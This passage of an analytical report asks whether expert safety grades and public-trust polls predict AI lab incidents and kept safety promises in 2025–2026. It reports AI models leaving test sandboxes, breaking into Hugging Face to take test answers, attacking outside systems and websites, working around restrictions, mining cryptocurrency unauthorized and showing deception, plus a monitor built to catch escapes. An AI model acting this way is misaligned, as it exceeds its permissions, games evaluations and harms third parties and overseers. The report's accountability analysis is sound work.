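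Better classification would help a little, but even perfect classification would miss incidents that nobody reported. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that tested whether eight language models could classify incidents as consistently as expert reviewers.

### The 2026 incidents beside the earlier scores

The table compares six labs' earlier scores with the main events reported in 2026. The trust figures are estimates for April 2025, equal to Morning Consult's spring 2026 results minus the change since then. The spring results would be a poor test because Morning Consult collected them after the Grok scandal.

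| Lab | Index score, Dec. 2025 | Current-harms grade, Dec. 2025 | Net trust, about April 2025 | Main events reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | C+ | +7 | Models attacked outside systems during tests; unintended actions on real websites; alleged role in a strike on an Iranian school |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | C- | +11 | Models broke into Hugging Face; lawsuits over users' deaths; criticism over two shootings |
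| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | C | +17 | Lawsuit over a Gemini user's suicide; settlement of lawsuits over Character.AI |
| xAI | 1.17 | F | +4 | Mass production of sexualized images, some of children |
| Meta | 1.10 | D+ | +13 | $375 million penalty in a children's safety case |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | D+ | +2 | No comparable event in the index's record |

Grok's problem with sexualized images began with an update in late December 2025, according to Booth. Researchers estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children, the Future of Life Institute reports. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. xAI first blamed users, then announced on 15 January that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Investigations found that people could still make such images in the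 separate Grok app.

The panel's F for current harms looks like an accurate warning here. But reviewers had ranked xAI fourth of eight overall, above Meta, so the overall score alone gave little warning. The reviewers could also draw on a precedent from July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler after an update relaxed its filters, as Stanford HAI describes. The public also trusted xAI less than most other labs, though slightly more than DeepSeek.

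**Lawsuits over deaths.** Several families are suing OpenAI. The parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide and that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards beforehand. A Texas couple allege that ChatGPT gave their son dangerous advice about combining drugs. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has since replaced the version he used. In the British Columbia shooting, OpenAI had banned the suspect's account months earlier without alerting police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized after the shooting and promised to strengthen the company's procedures for notifying police.

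Google's record includes either one lawsuit or six, depending on whether Google counts as a developer of Character.AI's chatbot. The Future of Life Institute lists six under Google DeepMind, one over Gemini and five settled suits over Character.AI, a company founded by former Google employees. One of the families called Google a "co-creator" of the chatbot, while Google says Character.AI designed and managed its own models. In the Gemini case, Google says the chatbot identified itself as AI and referred the man to a crisis hotline many times.

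These are allegations, and a settlement doesn't prove them. Even if all are true, comparing labs by number of lawsuits would mostly penalize those with the most users. The institute's record lists no such suit against Anthropic, which is consistent with its first place on the index but also with Claude's much smaller audience.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test left their test environment, broke into Hugging Face and obtained the test's answers from its live systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the activity. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar events, which it attributed to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left a test environment connected to the internet (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)).

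The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched further and found that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and an unreleased research model had targeted other organizations' systems. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.7 had targeted a real company's website in four separate runs, which could count as one incident or four depending on the counting rule. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

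Anthropic judged the severity to be limited. The models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. They had been told they were in a simulation, which explains some of their behavior. But when researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked, so its judgment was at fault as well as the test setup.

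Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked recent internal evaluations and found several badly configured environments that models had taken advantage of, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

On 9 October, Anthropic published another set of cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

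Taken at face value, these disclosures are evidence against the index, because the two labs it rated highest, Anthropic and OpenAI, reported the most alarming behavior by their own models. They are much weaker evidence against public trust, because both labs ranked in the middle on that measure.

### How honest reporting can make a lab look worse

Those disclosures are hard to interpret because labs can report different shares of their incidents. In an invented example, Lab A has 50 incidents in a year and reports 90 percent of them, while Lab B has 200 and reports 20 percent. Lab A therefore discloses 45 incidents and Lab B 40, although Lab B had four times as many.

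| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 50 | 200 |
| Share reported | 90% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 45 | 40 |

Lab B had four times as many incidents as Lab A, but it looks slightly safer because it reported a smaller share of them. With these shares, Lab B will look safer as long as it has fewer than 4.5 times as many incidents as Lab A (0.9 ÷ 0.2). An outsider who knew each lab's share could divide the reported number by it to recover the actual number. In practice, nobody outside a lab knows its share, and the lab may not know it either, because it may not have found all its incidents.

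Adjusting for the number of users can reverse the order again. If Lab A has 10 million users and Lab B has 100 million, the true rates are 5 incidents per million users at Lab A and 2 at Lab B. Lab B is safer per user, even though it is far less honest.

Adjusting for the number of users is also wrong for some incidents. It suits lawsuits over chatbot conversations, which should rise with the number of people chatting, but escapes from test environments should rise with the number and difficulty of the tests. A lab shouldn't get credit for having no escapes from hard cybersecurity tests if it never runs such tests.

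Anthropic found its cases by searching 481 million transcripts, and a lab that searched only a small fraction of that number would probably have found fewer. No comparable figure seems to exist for Google or xAI. The Hugging Face break-in is different because the victim noticed it, so it might have become public even if OpenAI had kept quiet.

The law does little to even out the reporting, because the EU and California, as Booth notes, require companies to report only the most serious incidents. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls the published totals "severe underestimates" because these thresholds are high and companies have commercial reasons not to report.

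One partial solution is to count only incidents that outsiders discover. For example, customers have reported that coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic deleted their files. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a Claude Code agent that reportedly deleted about 48,000 files, and others for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such reports don't depend on a lab's honesty. But counting only these incidents makes labs with few customers look safer, and it misses failures inside the company, which may include the most dangerous ones.

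Insurers could eventually collect better incident data, because customers have to describe their losses to make a claim. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database combining public incidents with private ones from policyholders. They also want the US government to require disclosure of severe incidents and to set up an anonymous, voluntary reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. If these systems recorded which model was involved, researchers could compare labs without relying on each lab's willingness to report its own incidents.

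### Why the index's new incident indicator spoils the test

The July 2026 index added an indicator for major safety incidents. It covers publicly reported incidents in which a company's AI products caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. The Future of Life Institute calls it a "reality check" on what companies say about their safety work. It belongs in the index for that reason, since a grade for current harms should take the Grok scandal into account.

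Nobody can use the July grades to test whether the index predicts the incidents of early 2026, because reviewers had read about those incidents before they graded. The institute says that real-world harms lowered the grades of companies with strong benchmark results. If the labs with low grades had more incidents, that's partly because the incidents lowered their grades.

Nobody can remove the indicator afterwards, because each reviewer gives one grade for the whole domain. Dropping the entire current-harms domain and averaging the other five letter grades would move xAI from seventh place to fifth. A better approach is to keep the July grades as they are and compare them only with incidents after 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosures would then count.

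But the reporting problem would remain, and the index makes it worse because another of its indicators gives labs credit for reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies. A lab that reports more can therefore earn a higher grade and have a longer incident record. High grades could then appear to predict more incidents, even if the index is good at identifying careful labs.

The new indicator also depends on what companies disclose, since an incident that a lab kept secret would not appear on its record. Anthropic's record includes a 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, which Anthropic itself discovered and made public. Alibaba Cloud's record includes an agent that mined cryptocurrency without permission during training, which the company's researchers described in a paper. Reviewers credited Alibaba for having "properly addressed" the problem.

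### What ratings in other sectors predict

Investors have used ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance conduct for decades, with mixed results. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their scores. Most of the disagreement arose because the agencies measured the same things differently, and very little came from how they weighted them. An earlier study, *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009), tested whether environmental ratings from KLD, then the most widely used agency, predicted pollution and regulatory violations. Companies with more "concerns", which mostly reflected poor past conduct, went on to have slightly more of both. The "strengths" KLD listed, such as good environmental programs, predicted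 neither. If AI labs are similar, a bad record should be a better guide to future incidents than a good policy, though polluters face inspections and mandatory reporting that AI labs mostly don't.

### What the record supports for each judgment

The evidence that expert grades predict incidents is strongest for the lowest grades. xAI's F for current harms followed one scandal and preceded a much larger one, which fits the finding about KLD's concerns. This is only one case, but it is some reason to treat a failing grade for current harms as a warning of more harm of the same kind. Nothing in the record shows that a lab with a C+ is less likely to have a serious incident than one with a C. The July disclosures can't show the opposite either until someone searches every lab's logs in the same way.

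There is even less evidence on whether scores based on company documents predict incidents. SaferAI rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks highest in 2025, and both labs' models attacked outside systems the following year. This doesn't show that good frameworks are useless, since the other labs may have missed similar incidents or kept them private. But a score for a written policy could hardly have predicted a misunderstanding between a lab and its testing partner about an internet connection.

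Public trust predicted incidents no better than expert grades did. Before the Grok scandal, people trusted xAI less than most other labs, but they trusted DeepSeek even less, and DeepSeek had no comparable incident. Meta had more net trust than OpenAI or Anthropic about a year before a jury penalized Meta over children's safety. Polls may be better at reflecting incidents after they happen than at predicting them. Over the year that included the Grok scandal, xAI's net trust fell more than that of any other AI brand in Morning Consult's table.

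No prediction market seems to cover incidents at a named lab, so there is no track record to judge. A useful market would have to count only incidents that outsiders discovered.

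## Do public trust or expert grades predict which promises are kept?

Neither has reliably predicted which promises labs keep. The four labs with the highest grades on the AI Safety Index all weakened their pledges to pause, and Google, whose AI brand Americans trust most, released a major model in 2025 three weeks before it published the model's safety document. Expert grades did somewhat better on one promise with a fixed deadline, but that could easily be luck because there were only six labs. Labs that have made more promises have more to break, so a count of broken promises is a poor way to compare them.

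### The retreat from pausing

Anthropic's retreat is the best documented. PC Gamer quotes the original pledge, in which Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards couldn't keep up. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that by 2025 Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

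On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying development and release in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as those able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
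- **All its competitors are careful.** If every lab with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

Neither promise covers what may be the most likely case, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless, so Anthropic could carry on in that case.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards planned for later models. It also argued that if a careful lab paused alone, the least careful labs would set the pace. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic didn't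 lower any safeguards already in place.

thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. They have a point, because labs were already competing hard in 2023, and a promise to pause is only worth much if it holds when competitors don't pause. In Anthropic's defense, it withdrew the promise openly rather than breaking it in secret. It explained the change at length and made it before reaching the levels at which it expected the old policy to become unworkable.

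OpenAI made its change earlier. In 2023 it promised to stop developing any model whose risk stayed above "high" after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index objected that OpenAI's requirements could now depend on what competitors did.

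Google DeepMind said in 2024 that if a model reached a danger threshold before its safeguards were ready, it would put the model on hold or take other protective steps. In version 3.0 of its framework, it allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. The index's reviewers concluded that the company had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. Semafor reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

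Meta had promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" level of risk. But SaferAI's researchers note that this threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, so Meta might not have to stop if a competitor's model could already do the same. The index's reviewers judged that Meta, too, had backed away from its commitment to pause. Meta does not seem to have publicly explained why.

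Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have since said they would support slowing or pausing development together. According to the Future of Life Institute, each said this would depend on well-funded labs in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first.

### Frameworks that became vaguer

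A lab can also weaken a promise by making it harder to check. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI's researchers were scoring them, so the researchers could compare the old and new wording.

| Company and subject | Earlier promise | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing | Outsiders will test its safeguards | It "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications |
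| xAI, police | It will notify them "immediately" | It "may notify" them |
| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold of, for example, twice the 2020–2024 pace | Threshold of substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

The researchers found no clear justification for these changes. They acknowledge that a company might simplify a document while improving its practices, but the new wording makes a future breach much harder to prove. An outsider could in principle test whether AI research had doubled its pace, but people could keep disagreeing about what counts as substantially faster.

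Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which makes its smaller retreats easier to find. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, as it had promised to do for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. But earlier that month it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, so it no longer had to protect its models from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people misusing a model, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect it.

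### Late reports and alleged breaches

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April, 22 days later. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish a report for every significant new public release. Google said the March version was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. In an August 2025 open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching the Seoul commitments. The White House promise has no deadline, so it's debatable whether Google broke it, but a safety report is much less useful to people who have already been using the model for three weeks.

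No court or regulator seems to have found a lab in breach of SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first prominent allegation under SB 53, made in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at this level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

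OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, it said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests suggested the model couldn't, but the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for long independent tasks, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode said the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

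OpenAI may have meant the narrower reading all along, but it published that reading alongside the model that benefited from it. More detailed frameworks would leave less room for such disputes, and Ziosi lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it closely monitored its experimental models, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It says that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also says OpenAI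 admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state brought the case under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. It may have avoided SB 53 because that law's incident-reporting rules exclude the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If the state proves its claims, this will be the most serious broken promise on record, because it concerns what a lab did rather than what it published. The index gave no warning of it and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same month as the break-in.

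On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their models had attacked outside systems.

### Giving up a release

OpenAI also appears to have shown restraint. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks.

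This is good evidence that failing a safety test can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI stopped this release because of its promises, since it was also under legal pressure. California had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena the day after the Reuters report, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI also gave up a release without stopping development, and it was selling a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

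### Why counting broken promises misleads

The table divides the nine labs in the July 2026 index into two groups. It counts the labs that had promised to halt both development and release, according to METR's December 2025 list, and the labs that the index's reviewers said had weakened their pause pledges.

| Labs | Made both pause pledges | Weakened them |
|---|---|---|
| Top four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta) | 4 | 4 |
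| Bottom five (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral) | 0 | 0 |

None of the bottom five had made both pledges, so they couldn't weaken them. The last column is therefore not evidence that Mistral is more trustworthy than Anthropic. The top four don't have a good record either, since all of them retreated.

A fairer measure would use only promises that an outsider can check by a certain date:

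promise-keeping rate = specific, dated promises met on time ÷ specific, dated promises that have come due

The count would include Anthropic's promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to send certain reports to outside reviewers within a week of giving them to its board. It wouldn't include the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, because the company says they aren't "hard commitments". Promises that a lab withdraws before they come due should appear in a separate column, or labs could raise the share they keep by withdrawing those they expect to break. The number of promises should appear too, since keeping 19 out of 20 is more impressive than keeping one out of one.

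The Seoul commitments allow a small test, because the Future of Life Institute published its first grades in December 2024, two months before the deadline for publishing a safety framework. All six labs it graded had promised to publish one.

| Lab | Index score, December 2024 | Published by about the deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | Yes |
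| Z.ai | 1.11 | No |
| xAI | 0.75 | Draft only |
| Meta | 0.65 | Yes |

The top three companies all published a framework. Z.ai didn't, and xAI published a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Both of these companies were in the bottom half, but that would happen by chance one time in five. Meta also had the lowest score but published on time, though The Midas Project judged its framework incomplete. Morning Consult's published table doesn't include Z.ai, so public trust can't be tested in the same way.

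A serious weakness of the measure is that it leaves out the most important promise, a pledge to pause, because that pledge depends on what a model can do and so has no date. A lab could publish every report on time and still refuse to stop when it should.

### Did trust or a safety brand make a difference?

The table shows Morning Consult's net trust figures next to the changes in each lab's promises. The 2025 figures are the same estimates used in the earlier test of incidents.

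| Lab | Net trust, about April 2025 | Net trust, March–April 2026 | Change to its promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | +17 | +23 | Vaguer framework, September 2025 |
| Meta | +13 | +8 | Weaker pause pledge by July 2026 |
| OpenAI | +11 | +9 | Exception for competitors, April 2025 |
| Anthropic | +7 | +8 | Dropped its pause pledge, February 2026 |
| xAI | +4 | about -2 | Vaguer framework, August 2025 |
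| DeepSeek | +2 | 0 | No framework to weaken |

High public trust doesn't seem to have made labs less likely to weaken their frameworks, because every lab with a framework weakened it. No lab clearly lost public trust as a result. Google gained the most trust in the year it made its framework vaguer, and xAI's loss of trust probably had far more to do with Grok's sexualized images than with the word "may" in its framework.

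When OpenAI added its exception, Anthropic already had a similar one. Anthropic dropped its pledge ten months later, but that gap overstates the difference between the two companies, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's safety-focused brand delayed the decision.

Anthropic's net trust rose slightly over the year, and it kept gaining business customers after it retreated from its pledge. Its dispute with the Pentagon peaked the same week as the retreat, though, so the effect of the new policy is hard to isolate. Most people had also never heard of the pledge. The experts noticed the change, but Anthropic's overall index score barely moved.

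### Does scoring change what labs do?

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the index's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the labs, citing as evidence the number of labs that now answer it. Full replies rose from two in the first edition to five in December 2025. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called the increase a win for transparency, but the number didn't rise again in July 2026.

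The index gives labs credit for answering its survey, which is a small change in conduct. Bad grades may also lead labs to stop answering. xAI had replied for every earlier edition but stopped after it received a D overall and an F for current harms. Mistral instead disputed its last-place ranking, telling Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls.

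Safety frameworks are a better test, but the evidence is mixed. Meta and xAI had the two lowest scores in December 2024, and both published something two months later. But they had agreed to do so at Seoul in May 2024, before anyone graded them. Meta's framework has since become more detailed and its grade has risen, but the Future of Life Institute itself notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still had no framework in July 2026, although each had received bad grades in at least two rounds.

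Incidents and lawsuits may influence labs more than grades do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face. One expert told Fortune that tougher rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by making things harder for competitors.

The institute publishes recommendations for each lab, so it could test its own influence. In July 2026, for example, it told OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's internal safety advisers. If labs carry out these recommendations more often than similar improvements that nobody asked them for, the index probably has some effect.

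### The Accord's deadlines

The White House accord is a better test because its first deadlines haven't passed. Each of the six companies has three steps to take by 31 December 2026, including hiring an outside auditor, and is supposed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. That makes 24 results, which anyone can check if the companies announce what they have done.

xAI ranks last of the five companies in both public trust and the index, so a broken promise by xAI wouldn't show which predicts better. Google's record would be more revealing, because the public trusts it most while the experts rank it behind Anthropic and OpenAI. If Google missed deadlines that Anthropic and OpenAI met, that would favor the expert grades, and the reverse would favor public trust.

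All six companies may well meet every deadline, since hiring an auditor is far easier than pausing a model. If they do, the results won't show whether either ranking predicts which promises are kept. A harder test would be whether each company gives its auditor enough access to find problems and lets the auditor publish what it finds, but the accord's first deadlines don't require either.
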